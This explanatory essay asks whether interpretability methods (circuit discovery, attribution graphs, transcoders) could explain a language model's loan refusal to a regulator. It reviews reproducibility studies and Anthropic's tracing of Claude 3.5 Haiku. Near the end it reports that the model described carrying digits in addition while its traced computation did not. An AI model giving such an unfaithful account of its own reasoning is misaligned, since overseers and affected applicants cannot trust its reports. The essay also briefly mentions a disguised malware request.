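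Mahale took every option from published software and preregistered the analysis. Two of the replacement methods don't use corrupted prompts, so the options allow 18,480 distinct combinations. One scoring method crashed on the software library's own standard task, which left 15,840. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of these (52.3 percent), and the other 7,561 produced a result.

A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement like one a company might put in its technical file under Annex IV of the AI Act. The statement identifies whether the behaviour lies mainly in early, middle or late layers, and whether the circuit has few, a moderate number or many components. The Act doesn't prescribe this wording, or any statement about circuits, so the program reflects Mahale's interpretation of what a filing would contain.

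The statements differed in 73.2 percent of all pairs. The most common statement, which made up 41.1 percent of the total, placed the behaviour in early layers and many components. The second most common, at 28.5 percent, placed it in late layers and few components. The median pair of circuits shared only 4 percent of the edges that appeared in either circuit.

### The flip rate and the filing test

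Mahale calls the share of differing pairs the flip rate. If $N$ analyses produce several different statements, and $n_c$ of them produce statement $c$, the flip rate is

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N-1)}$$

Suppose ten analysts examine the loan model. Six trace the refusal to early layers, three to late layers and one to middle layers. If we count each pair in both orders, there are $10 \times 9 = 90$ pairs, of which $6 \times 5 + 3 \times 2 + 1 \times 0 = 36$ agree. The flip rate, the share of pairs that disagree, is $1 - 36/90 = 0.6$.

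The filing test uses a simpler number, the share of analyses that produce the most common statement. A statement passes at tolerance $\alpha$ if this share is at least $1 - \alpha$. Mahale set three tolerances in advance, requiring shares of 95, 90 and 80 percent. The invented loan case, at 60 percent, and GPT-2 small, at 41.1 percent, fail all three. Mahale also wrote a version of the statement for the person affected by a decision. Even its simplest form, which has only two possible wordings, fails at 72.9 percent.

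Even with a pass at the loosest tolerance, analysts would often disagree. If eight of the ten analysts agreed and the other two shared a different view, two analysts picked at random would disagree 36 percent of the time.

The test's main attraction is that the regulator doesn't have to decide which analytic choices are correct. The company lists the choices that a competent analyst could defend, with a source for each, publishes the program that writes the statements, and reports how many analyses agree. But the company could list only choices that lead to the same answer, or write a program that always reports something as vague as "several layers contribute", which would guarantee 100 percent agreement. The regulator would therefore have to set both the list of choices and the minimum content of the statements. Agreement also wouldn't show that an explanation is true, because all the analyses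 could share the same flaw.

### How much of the disagreement comes from circuit size

The headline figure of 73.2 percent falls sharply when the analysts have more in common.

| What the analyses share, besides the model and task | Pairs whose statements differ |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | 73.2% |
| The same replacement for removed activations | 70.1% |
| The same metric | 59.4% |
| The same circuit size | 27.5% |
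| The same circuit size, with statements that name only the layers | 27.1% |

Circuit size, which results from the threshold and the metric, matters more than any of the seven choices. Circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges in a model that has 32,491. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or more edges produced the same statement. Judging by the counts, this must have been the most common statement, the one about early layers, and these circuits make up 87 percent of those that produced it.

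This weakens the apparent contradiction between the two most common statements, although Mahale says they contradict each other and a reader of the two filings would certainly think so. In the circuit that Wang and colleagues described, some heads detect the repeated name and later heads copy the other name to the output. An analysis that keeps ten edges and one that keeps almost a third of the model could each describe part of that process, and the program reports only the band of layers that dominates.

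The 27 percent figure averages two very different groups. At each size from 10 to 2,000 edges, between 34 and 58 percent of pairs differed, while at 5,000 and 10,000 edges none did. A circuit of 10,000 edges is of little use as an explanation, so the range of 34 to 58 percent is probably a better guide to what a regulator would encounter. The circuits do contain real information, however. Among circuits of equal size, statements from randomly drawn circuits differed in 42.3 percent of pairs, compared with 27.5 percent for circuits the software found.

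The discarded analyses also affect the result. The threshold removed only 0.3 percent of the analyses that used comprehensiveness, a metric of how much damage removing the circuit does, but 78 percent of those that used sufficiency, a metric of how well the circuit works alone. Comprehensiveness therefore accounted for 52 percent of the remaining analyses instead of the planned 25 percent, and a more even mix could have produced a higher or lower flip rate.

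The study covers one task on one small model from 2019. Mahale has registered a replication on Pythia-160m, a model from a different family, but had not run it when the August version appeared. Larger models have more components where analysts could locate a behaviour, but Mahale doesn't predict whether this would raise or lower the flip rate.

### Scores that depend on how the analyst removes things

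The choice of metric and ablation also affects how good a circuit appears to be. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared the procedures of seven well-known studies and found that no two were the same. It then retested the 26-head circuit, which had kept 87 percent of GPT-2 small's logit difference in the original work.

Removing individual edges instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. The score fell when replacement activations came from single prompts instead of averages, and again when components were removed at every word position instead of only those the circuit left out. Some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100 percent, meaning the circuit favors the right name more strongly than the full model does. Others gave scores below zero, meaning the circuit favors the wrong name.

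Even the order of the arithmetic can change a circuit's score. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average of 2 by the model's average of 2.25 gives a score of 89 percent. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75 and 200, which average 138 percent, and a company could truthfully report either score.

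Scores also vary widely between sentences, which an average doesn't show. Miller and colleagues found that the middle half of the scores could span up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Knowing that a circuit matches the model on average is therefore little help to an applicant contesting one refusal.

Some of these differences are legitimate because different ablations test for different things. Miller and colleagues showed this with a tiny transformer built from a known program that computes what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its edges carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Replacing that edge's activation with one from another prompt therefore changes nothing, which suggests the edge isn't part of the circuit, but setting the activation to zero destroys the information, which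 suggests it is. When the search used the same kind of ablation that defined the correct circuit, all three automated methods they tried recovered that circuit perfectly.

A similar choice could affect what the regulator learns about the loan model. If the analyst replaces activations with ones from other loan files, he removes only what varies between files. A tendency to refuse that the model applies to every applicant would stay in place, so his explanation would omit it.

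### Circuits as estimates from a sample

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) argue that researchers should treat a circuit as an estimate that would vary with the sample, like a poll result. When they measured the effect of each edge in GPT-2 small exactly, it often varied between prompts by about half its average size. A popular method that approximates these effects from gradients was noisier, and its variation often exceeded the average effect.

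One study repeated the search for a circuit on 100 resampled versions of each dataset, using three models and three tasks. It measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of edges they share by the number that appear in either. For instance, two circuits of ten edges each that share seven have an overlap of $7/13$, or 0.54. The average overlap across all models and tasks was 0.56. With newly generated or reworded prompts, it was about 0.8.

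Changing the settings had a larger effect. In a version of Llama with a billion parameters, some settings produced circuits whose overlap with the most typical circuit was below 0.1. But these circuits had only 3 to 33 edges, so a few edges could change the overlap a lot. On the sentences about two names, the circuits also gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69 percent of prompts. Explanations that fit this badly are likely to differ from one another, so the low overlap is weak evidence of whether good explanations would differ.

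Méloux and colleagues also distinguish this instability from the theoretical result that several explanations can fit the same network. More data or better estimates could reduce the instability, but neither would help if the evidence fits several explanations equally well. Their measurements can't show how much of the disagreement comes from each cause.

### Different circuits that do the same thing

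A regulator might not mind if two analysts list different edges, as long as both circuits do the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues found such a case in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026). They tested five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters on a copying task. The model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, and has to continue with D. They searched for circuits separately with rare and common words, three times for each frequency range, and obtained 75 circuits.

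The searches found different circuits. In the largest model, only 21 to 27 percent of edges appeared in all three searches that used words of the same frequency. Yet a circuit's accuracy on data from another search was within about 2 percent of its accuracy on its own data. Edges that the software had selected for only one frequency range helped almost as much with the others. When the researchers swapped activations between prompts with rare and common words in the four larger models, the output changed accordingly at least 94 percent of the time.

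To check that these tests could detect a difference, the researchers trained small transformers that had two separate ways of answering. A cue at the start of the prompt told the model either to copy from the prompt or to use a memorised table. Edges that belonged to only one way of answering gave no benefit on the other, so the tests could distinguish different mechanisms, at least in these six models.

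Mahale's results point the other way. On average, two of those circuits agreed in 60 percent of cases on whether a sentence came out right, but chance alone would produce almost as much agreement. Two circuits that are each right on 90 percent of sentences, for instance, would agree on 82 percent even if their errors were unrelated. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

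Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Mahale's circuits scored 0.015, and Mahale concludes that they are not interchangeable.

The conflict is smaller than it looks. Mahale's smallest circuits were right on about 51 percent of sentences, roughly what guessing between the two names would achieve, and guesses don't correlate. The largest were right on about 95 percent and agreed on 92 percent, so for most purposes they did the same thing. But their kappa was still below 0.05, which means their few failures mostly fell on different sentences. This matters when a regulator asks about one particular applicant.

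The studies also used different search methods. Bayat Makou and colleagues removed edges one at a time and chose thresholds that kept most of each model's accuracy. They also tried a gradient-based shortcut from the same family as the methods used by Mahale and by Méloux and colleagues. For every model except the smallest, it recovered only 2 to 15 percent of the accuracy at the same circuit size. Weak search methods may therefore explain some of the instability in the other two studies, although those studies used other tasks.

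The copying result may not extend to loan decisions either, because copying has one known mechanism, which all the circuits shared. A model that can refuse an applicant because of her repayments or her postcode has two mechanisms, and if two analysts each found a different one, their circuits would not be interchangeable.

### Three accounts of how a network combines permutations

Experts have also reached different explanations of the same kind of network without any automated search. These networks have one hidden layer and learn to combine permutations, which are ways of rearranging a set of objects. For example, a network receives two permutations of five objects and must output the single permutation that has the same effect as applying both in turn.

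Two peer-reviewed papers studied the same setup and reached different explanations of how the network combines permutations. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network represents each permutation as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices and converts the product back into a permutation. Stander and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the setup and concluded that each neuron deals with a set of permutations, such as all those that move the first object to third place. If the right answer lies outside that set, the neuron increases the probability the network assigns to the answers outside it.

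In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that each paper had correctly described a property of individual neurons, but neither had explained precisely how the neurons combine to produce the answer. The matrix account left the central step, the multiplication, unexplained. The set-based account allowed many different weights, including some that would make the network perform badly. Their own explanation includes both properties and adds a rule for how the neurons combine.

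Someone who understands a network should be able to prove that it is accurate without trying every input. To test the proposed explanation, the researchers wrote a program that uses it to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy, and ran the program on 100 networks trained on permutations of five objects. For 45 of them, it guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy in about a third of the time needed to try all 14,400 pairs of permutations. A similar program based on the sets account could not guarantee any accuracy for any of the networks. This doesn't prove that account false, since the program may rely on needlessly pessimistic assumptions.

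For about half of the networks, the new explanation also guaranteed nothing. Wu and colleagues inspected these networks and found that many did not fit their explanation, and they claim to understand only about half of the networks they examined. They knew to look because the guarantees had failed, which is an advantage over a test based on agreement. By contrast, Stander and colleagues had supported the sets account with ablation-style experiments, and Wu and colleagues got similar results when they repeated those experiments on a network for which that account could not be true.

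Working out how a network with a single hidden layer works took about 20 months, from the first paper to the third. The regulator would have to decide the applicant's complaint much sooner. She also cannot use the same kind of proof, because nobody has an explanation of a commercial language model precise enough to base one on.

### Fixed protocols, reported uncertainty and continuous review

The most obvious remedy is to prescribe the method. If a rule fixed all seven of Mahale's choices, two analysts would nearly always file the same statement. Similarly, car manufacturers all follow the same procedure when testing fuel consumption, so their figures are comparable even if they don't match what drivers achieve on the road. But a different protocol might have produced a different statement about the same model, and agreement between analysts under one protocol wouldn't show which statement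 was right. Work by Miller and colleagues suggests that a protocol should at least begin with the question the explanation has to answer, because this determines which ablation is appropriate.

Fixing only some of the choices would help less, and a standards body could easily pick the wrong ones. In Mahale's study, the replacement method and the type of corruption together explained 79 percent of the variation in circuit size, while the metric explained less than 1 percent. Yet fixing the metric increased agreement between the statements more than fixing any other single choice did. A body that looked only at the circuits would have standardised the replacement method and left 70 percent of the pairs in conflict.

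Companies could instead report how uncertain their explanations are. Méloux and colleagues suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets, though they describe this threshold as tentative. To meet it, two ten-edge circuits would have to share nine edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend searching several times and keeping only the edges that appear in most of the results, which raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points in their experiments. However, repeated searches take a lot of computing time. Their 75 circuits took about 736 hours of GPU time, for models with at most 1.4 billion parameters.

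A regulator could use such figures to decide how much weight to give an explanation. If 95 percent of reasonable analyses found that the postcode played no part in a refusal, the company would have a serious defence, but if only 41 percent did, it would have almost none. The figures would help the applicant less, because she cannot contest a distribution of possible reasons.

Lan and colleagues propose changing how the research community checks its work, using the dispute over permutations as their main example. They want a public platform where researchers can post replications, failed attempts and criticisms of published findings at any time, instead of scattering them over forums and social media. Over time, experts would turn the lessons into short guidelines for auditors. Software would record which assumptions and experiments each claim depends on, and warn everyone relying on the claim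 if one of them turned out to be false. Biology and medicine have comparable standards, such as the minimum information that researchers must report about certain genetic experiments.

Researchers could object that standards come too early for a young field or would discourage new methods. Lan and colleagues answer that the guidelines should be minimal and open to revision, and that nobody should rely on the system before it has matured in practice. They acknowledge that they have not yet recruited users or worked out how to enforce the guidelines, and that thorough checks on the largest models could cost too much.

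Continuous review would probably improve companies' methods, but it would help less with an individual filing. Wu and colleagues could resolve the dispute over permutations because anyone can train such a network on an ordinary computer. Outside researchers can't rerun an analysis of a commercial model whose weights are secret, so the second analyst would have to work for the company or for an authority with the legal power to inspect the model.

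## Tracing single outputs in production models

A company that owns a model's weights can run experiments that outsiders can't. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published diagrams of the steps behind some answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to make these diagrams, called attribution graphs. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to questions on subjects including geography, poetry, arithmetic and medicine. For a model in commercial use, these graphs are probably the closest thing to what the regulator wants to know about the refused loan.

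### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Neurons are real parts of the model, but they make poor units for such a diagram because many of them respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in the loan model might be active on overdue bills, cake recipes and dates in March, so naming it would explain little. Researchers suspect that models represent more concepts than they have neurons and therefore spread each concept over many neurons.

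A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to undo this. It converts the activations at one point in the model into a much longer list of numbers, then reconstructs the activations from that list. Training rewards accurate reconstructions and penalises non-zero entries, so only a few entries are active on any token. Each entry is called a feature, and researchers work out what it stands for by reading the texts that activate it most.

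Autoencoders can show which concepts are present before and after a feed-forward block, but not how the block computes one from the other. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out that an autoencoder feature typically combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own non-linear function. Tracing the feature through the block means accounting for all of them, which can make the circuit too large to analyse. They explored transcoders as an alternative. A transcoder learns to imitate the block's calculation, producing the same output from the same input with only a few features active at a time, whereas an autoencoder only reconstructs the activations it receives.

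Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of the feed-forward block in that layer and in every later one. The imitation of the block at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ holds the activations of the features at layer $\ell'$, and each matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ converts them into a contribution to layer $\ell$. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active on any token. The researchers also trained one with 10 million features for a small 18-layer model that they used to develop the method.

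### How researchers build an attribution graph

The procedure has six steps:

1. The researchers put the transcoder in place of the feed-forward blocks. This gives a replacement model made of features and the original attention heads.
2. They run the original model on the prompt, record where its attention heads attend and how it rescales the residual stream, and hold both fixed. At each layer they add an error term, which is the difference between the output of the original block and the transcoder's imitation of it.
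3. They calculate how much each active feature contributed to every later feature and to the output.
4. They prune the graph by deleting the features and connections with little influence on the output.
5. They read sample texts for the remaining features, label them, and gather those with similar roles into groups called supernodes.
6. They suppress or boost these groups in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

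Freezing attention in the second step reduces the third to addition. The total input to a feature $t$ is

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of an earlier feature and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to $t$ on this prompt. Suppose a feature that makes the model write "decline" has three inputs. A feature for high repayments has an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5, so it contributes 2.0. A feature for self-employment contributes $3 \times 0.4 = 1.2$, and an error term contributes 0.8. The total is 4.0, of which half comes from the repayments and a fifth has no explanation.

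With the error terms added, the substitute model gives exactly the same output as the original. The error terms guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the graph is right. They are also specific to one prompt, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the two models therefore behave identically only on that prompt.

Without pruning, even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. Ameisen and colleagues usually cut the number of features by a factor of ten while losing about 20 percent of the behaviour the graph explained. They then calculate a completeness score, which is the share of the input to the important features that comes from other remaining features or the prompt rather than from error terms or deleted features. For one prompt that asked for an acronym, the default setting left 55 features and a score of 0.70, while a milder setting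 left 236 features and a score of 0.87. The smaller graph is far easier to understand but accounts for less of what happened.

### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly continues "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The same output could come from working out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas, or from a link between Dallas and Austin that the model learned from similar sentences in its training data.

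In the attribution graph that Lindsey and colleagues computed, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the name of a capital. The Texas features and the capital-promoting features then activate features that promote "Austin". The Dallas features also connect directly to the "Austin" features, so the model seems to use both a two-step path through Texas and a direct path.

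To test this, the researchers suppressed one group of features at a time in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the features that promote naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for "capital", the features that promote naming a capital weakened and the Texas features hardly changed. When they suppressed the features that promote naming a capital, the model continued with something other than a capital.

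They also built a graph for the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a group of California features. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The method is similar to activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another. This is the most convincing of the tests because random damage to the network would be very unlikely to produce the capital of California.

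These tests show that the route through Texas exists and can determine the answer, but they don't measure how much it contributed to the original answer. The researchers pushed features to a negative multiple of their original value rather than just switching them off. Some other swaps needed much stronger changes than the one to California, mostly when the new features stood for something other than a US state. The researchers also usually tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. However, they settled their labels and groups before measuring any effects, so they could not adjust them to fit the results. Since the shortcut exists too, a company that had to name a single cause would face the same choice as with the two lending neurons.

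A medical example is closer to a loan decision. The researchers asked the model to name one other symptom to check for in a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had pain in her upper abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. It answered "visual disturbances". The prompt does not mention pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but features for that condition were active and promoted the answer. The pregnancy contributed most to activating these features, followed by the blood pressure. When the researchers suppressed them, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct problem instead.

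A similar graph for a refused loan might show that repayments contributed more to the refusal than self-employment did. But the medical case was a textbook one with an obvious diagnosis. In another case, about a man with fatigue and swollen ankles, the model suggested asking about chest pain, and the researchers could not tell from the graph whether the model was weighing two possible diagnoses. Loan files that lead to complaints are more likely to resemble the second case.

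### What the graphs leave out

The researchers say they chose their published examples from the method's successes. Their figures better indicate how it performs in general.

| Measure | Result | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts on which the graph gave satisfying insight | About a quarter | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Outputs for which the replacement model, without error terms, had the same most likely next token | 50% | 18-layer research model |
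| Reconstruction error of the transcoder, where 0 is a perfect copy | 21.7% | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| The same error | 11.5% | 18-layer research model |
| Time to understand a graph when the method works, before further tests | 1 to 2 hours | Claude 3.5 Haiku |

Ameisen and colleagues got the 50 percent figure by testing only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence, which excludes the easy ones. A loan recommendation on which the model is split 60:40 would also be one of the harder cases. They report this match only for the small model. The figure for Claude 3.5 Haiku could be lower because its reconstruction error is larger.

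An error term has no inputs in the graph, so a trace that reaches one stops there. When the researchers traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's response to a malware request disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms. The model refused the request, but the researchers could not trace the refusal back to those words. They think the transcoder did badly because the text was unlike ordinary prompts. A loan file full of abbreviations and half-empty tables might cause a similar problem.

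Freezing attention causes a different gap, because the graph shows what information an attention head moved from one word to another but not why the head attended to that word. When Ameisen and colleagues asked in what year the Second World War ended and offered three answers, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose (B), 1945. The graph showed that the model wrote "B" because there was a "B" earlier in the prompt, but not how it had recognised 1945 as the right answer. If a bank's software asks the model to choose between "(A) approve" and "(B) decline", a graph could likewise fail to show why the model chose to decline.

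Graphs also show only active features, although an output can depend on a feature that stayed inactive. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features that promote answers such as "I cannot find a record of this person" are active by default. When the user asks about Michael Jordan, features for well-known people suppress these default features, and the model names his sport. The researchers had to compare prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin to find this. Similarly, a model might refuse a loan because nothing in the file activated a feature for adequate security. An analyst would then have to guess that such a feature exists and add it to the graph by hand.

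Even a transcoder that reproduced the original blocks' outputs exactly might compute them differently. Ameisen and colleagues found that the influence of one feature on another in their graphs predicted fairly well what happened when they removed the first feature, with a correlation of 0.72. When they disturbed the model and its substitute in the same way, the effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

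Cross-layer features can hide steps too. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", single-layer transcoders produced a chain in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the repeated Copenhagen features with features in the first layer, and the exchange with Denmark disappeared from the graph. Training can encourage this, because one feature that writes to many layers may add less to the training loss than a chain of separate features. The simpler graph is easier to read, but if the model actually uses that chain, the graph misrepresents how the model got its answer.

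The labels can also be wrong. When the researchers checked features against every possible two-digit addition problem, they found that they had mislabelled some by relying on sample texts. They had labelled one feature as detecting any sum ending in 5, but it detects only the addition of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. In a loan file, an analyst could easily confuse a feature for postcodes in poor areas with one for low incomes, and nobody could check it against every possible file. Features can also be narrower than their labels suggest. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve.

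For these reasons, a graph without a postcode feature would do little to show that the bank's model ignored postcodes. Lindsey and colleagues make the same point about safety audits, where they see a very significant chance that the method would miss the relevant computation. A graph with a postcode feature would be much stronger evidence that the model used postcodes, if intervening on that feature changed the recommendation.

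### Attention, automation and open tools

Within months, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled part of the gap left by frozen attention. How strongly a head attends from one word to another depends on a score, which the model calculates from the residual streams at the two positions:

$$\text{score} = x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k$$

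Here $x_q$ is the stream at the position that might receive information, $x_k$ is the stream at the position that might supply it, and $W_{QK}$ is a matrix built from the head's parameters. If the researchers write each stream as a sum of features plus an error, the score becomes a sum with one term for each pair of features. They can then list the pairs that raised the score most.

In the question about the war, these pairs showed that certain heads tend to attend to "correct answer" features, and do so more strongly when the prompt requires a choice between options. When the researchers suppressed these features on option B and activated them on another option, the model's answer shifted toward that option. For a bank's multiple-choice prompt, the same method might show which features marked "decline" as the correct option, but the analyst would still have to find out what activated those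 features.

The extension also has limitations. To keep track of individual heads, the researchers replaced transcoders with sparse autoencoders at every layer. As a result, contributions through feed-forward blocks are no longer simple sums and may hold only for the prompt being studied. On one prompt, they had to intervene on between 3 and 10 percent of the heads they considered, and they suspect that other heads were compensating, as in the experiments on self-repair. They needed fewer than half as many when they held the remaining heads' attention patterns fixed. The method also cannot automatically show why a head ignored all the other words. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) instead trains a substitute for the attention layers, with far more heads than the original but only a few active on each token.

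Other researchers can now use the basic method on open models. Anthropic (2025) released software for this in May, with graphs that anyone can explore on the website Neuronpedia. Neuronpedia has since published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. Goodfire tried the method on a simple mechanism that researchers already understood, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides a library for training cross-layer transcoders. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extended the approach to the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, which processes both images and text, but human experts still had to derive the final circuit from the graph. Outsiders can use this work to examine the method, but they cannot use it to check a graph of Claude itself.

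Transcoders have improved more slowly. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports an average completeness score of 0.902 and a replacement score of 0.617 for its best design over 100 prompts. The replacement score is stricter because it measures how much of the influence on the output can be traced through features all the way back to the prompt. The remaining 38 percent starts from error terms. The best design chooses the most active features across all layers at once. A version that chose the same number layer by layer had a replacement score of 0.577, so the change closed only a small part of the gap to a perfect score.

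Automation has done more to reduce the labour. In 2025 Ameisen and colleagues found no automatic method that could group features well enough for all their purposes. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model group features using descriptions of them. For 97 of 100 prompts like the Dallas one, the model produced a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas. By automated measures, its groups were as interpretable as those made by people. Patel and colleagues then had it annotate 1,000 graphs of sentences from Wikipedia, and used another model to select those that deserved a person's attention. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a different way to group features, and *ADAG* (2026) generates written descriptions of the groups from the words that activate them and the outputs they promote.

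The 97 percent is weaker evidence for a regulator than it sounds. Researchers already knew that the capitals prompts have an intermediate step and what it should be, but nobody knows in advance which steps lead to a loan refusal. Good grouping also can't fix a graph that is missing attention or has large error terms. Still, the result means a company could no longer object that a specialist would have to label every graph by hand.

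### Model size and length of output

Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to be the most capable production model with published attribution graphs that researchers have tested by intervention. Anthropic has not disclosed its parameter count and released it in October 2024, so it is well behind the models that AI companies sell now. Among models of known size, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, built a graph for Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, though they used neurons as the units. They studied expressions of distress that they had induced by steering the model on a short prompt, not an ordinary answer.

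Each graph explains one token. The longest output that Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic treated as a whole seems to be a line of verse. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They traced the last word and found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. A separate graph showed that the "rabbit" features had also helped produce the word "like".

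The researchers tested this on 25 other poems by activating features for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break. In 70 percent of cases the model ended the line with the chosen word, which usually required a different sentence. This is good evidence that one set of features can shape several later words. But the researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder had missed them or because the model doesn't always choose the last word in advance.

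A written loan recommendation is far longer. With 235 active features per token, a 3,000-token file would produce about 705,000 active features before pruning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* traces connections from only the 7,500 most influential features of each graph, partly because larger graphs strain memory. Covering a 1,000-token answer would take 1,000 graphs, and about three quarters of those graphs might explain little. Reading them all would take between 1,000 and 2,000 hours at the 2025 rate.

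In practice, an analyst would choose a few decisive words and trace any earlier sentences they depended on. In its summary of the 2025 work, Anthropic estimated that understanding the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours. It said it would have to improve the method, and perhaps use AI to interpret the results, before it could trace the thousands of words that models now write while working on a problem.

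### Features and the parameters behind them

An attribution graph doesn't show which parameters caused the refusal, which is what the regulator asked. Its features belong to a transcoder that the company trained after the loan model, and the loan model would work the same without it. The loan model's own parameters do enter the calculation, because information travels between words through the original attention heads. But the graph combines all the routes between two features into a single number, which doesn't show how much each head contributed.

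Some features correspond to particular parts of the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched 13 open transcoders for models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families for features that read and write in almost the same way as a single neuron. Such features made up over half of all feature activity in the late layers of most of the models. In attribution graphs, they accounted for at least 40 percent of the features in the last third of the layers for all but one transcoder. They were much rarer in early layers.

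For such a feature, the company could name the neuron and therefore its parameters. In the gated feed-forward blocks that the researchers studied, each neuron has three lists of weights, each as long as the residual stream is wide. In a 70-billion-parameter model whose stream is 8,192 numbers wide, naming one neuron would mean naming only 24,576 parameters. The match between feature and neuron is imperfect, though. In one layer they examined, the typical feature was active only about a third as often as its neuron. The neuron also did other things, which the feature's label would leave out.

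The remaining features are harder to connect to the model. They varied more when the researchers retrained a transcoder from a different random starting point. Roughly 30 percent of features had a close match in the second version when the transcoders had about 32,000 features, but only about 2 percent did when they had about a million. Two analysts who each trained a large transcoder on the loan model could therefore produce graphs that share few features, even before making any of the choices that Mahale varied. Their features might still represent similar concepts in different ways, but a regulator could not establish that by comparing lists.

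Shabalin and Piotrowski think neurons are a better basis for explanations than researchers have commonly assumed. When they kept only the most active neurons in each layer and added a simple correction, the substitute's next-token predictions were closer to the original model's than those made with transcoders. Neurons were much worse at representing very specific things, such as particular two-word phrases. Attribution graphs built from neurons traced a smaller share of the influence to the prompt than graphs built from one family of transcoders, but not a smaller share than graphs built from another.

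If a rule required companies to name parameters, they could comply for part of a graph by naming neurons, but they would have to omit the rest or force it into a description in terms of parameters. A rule that also accepted features would let companies report more of what their researchers had found. That rule would also need to require tests on the original model, because features in a substitute network do not themselves cause the original model's output.

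### The model's own account of its reasoning

Instead of tracing a refusal, the bank could ask the model why it recommended one. The answer would take seconds and the applicant could read it. Many models also write out chain-of-thought reasoning before they answer. Either explanation may not match the computation that produced the recommendation.

In one simple case, a model's explanation of its answer did not match the computation that researchers traced. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered that 36 plus 59 is 95. When Lindsey and colleagues asked how it had got this, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. The attribution graph for "95" showed two calculations running in parallel. One estimated the sum, with a feature for "near 92". The other used something like a memorised table, in which a number ending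 in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95, and the graph contained no step that carried a 1.

The researchers also tested the traced method by suppressing some of its features. When they suppressed the features for a final 6, the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the final digit of 9 plus 9. When they suppressed the features for a final 9, it answered 91, which doesn't fit that pattern. They therefore warn against drawing strong conclusions from the exact numbers. But when they suppressed the calculation of the last digit, the features for the sum's approximate size stayed mostly intact, as expected if the model calculates the two separately.

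Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned. It learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but it learned to add through a different process, which produced the two parallel calculations. Nothing in training forced the description to match the calculations. A loan model could similarly learn from thousands of texts that banks refuse people because of high repayments, and then give that reason regardless of what caused a particular refusal.

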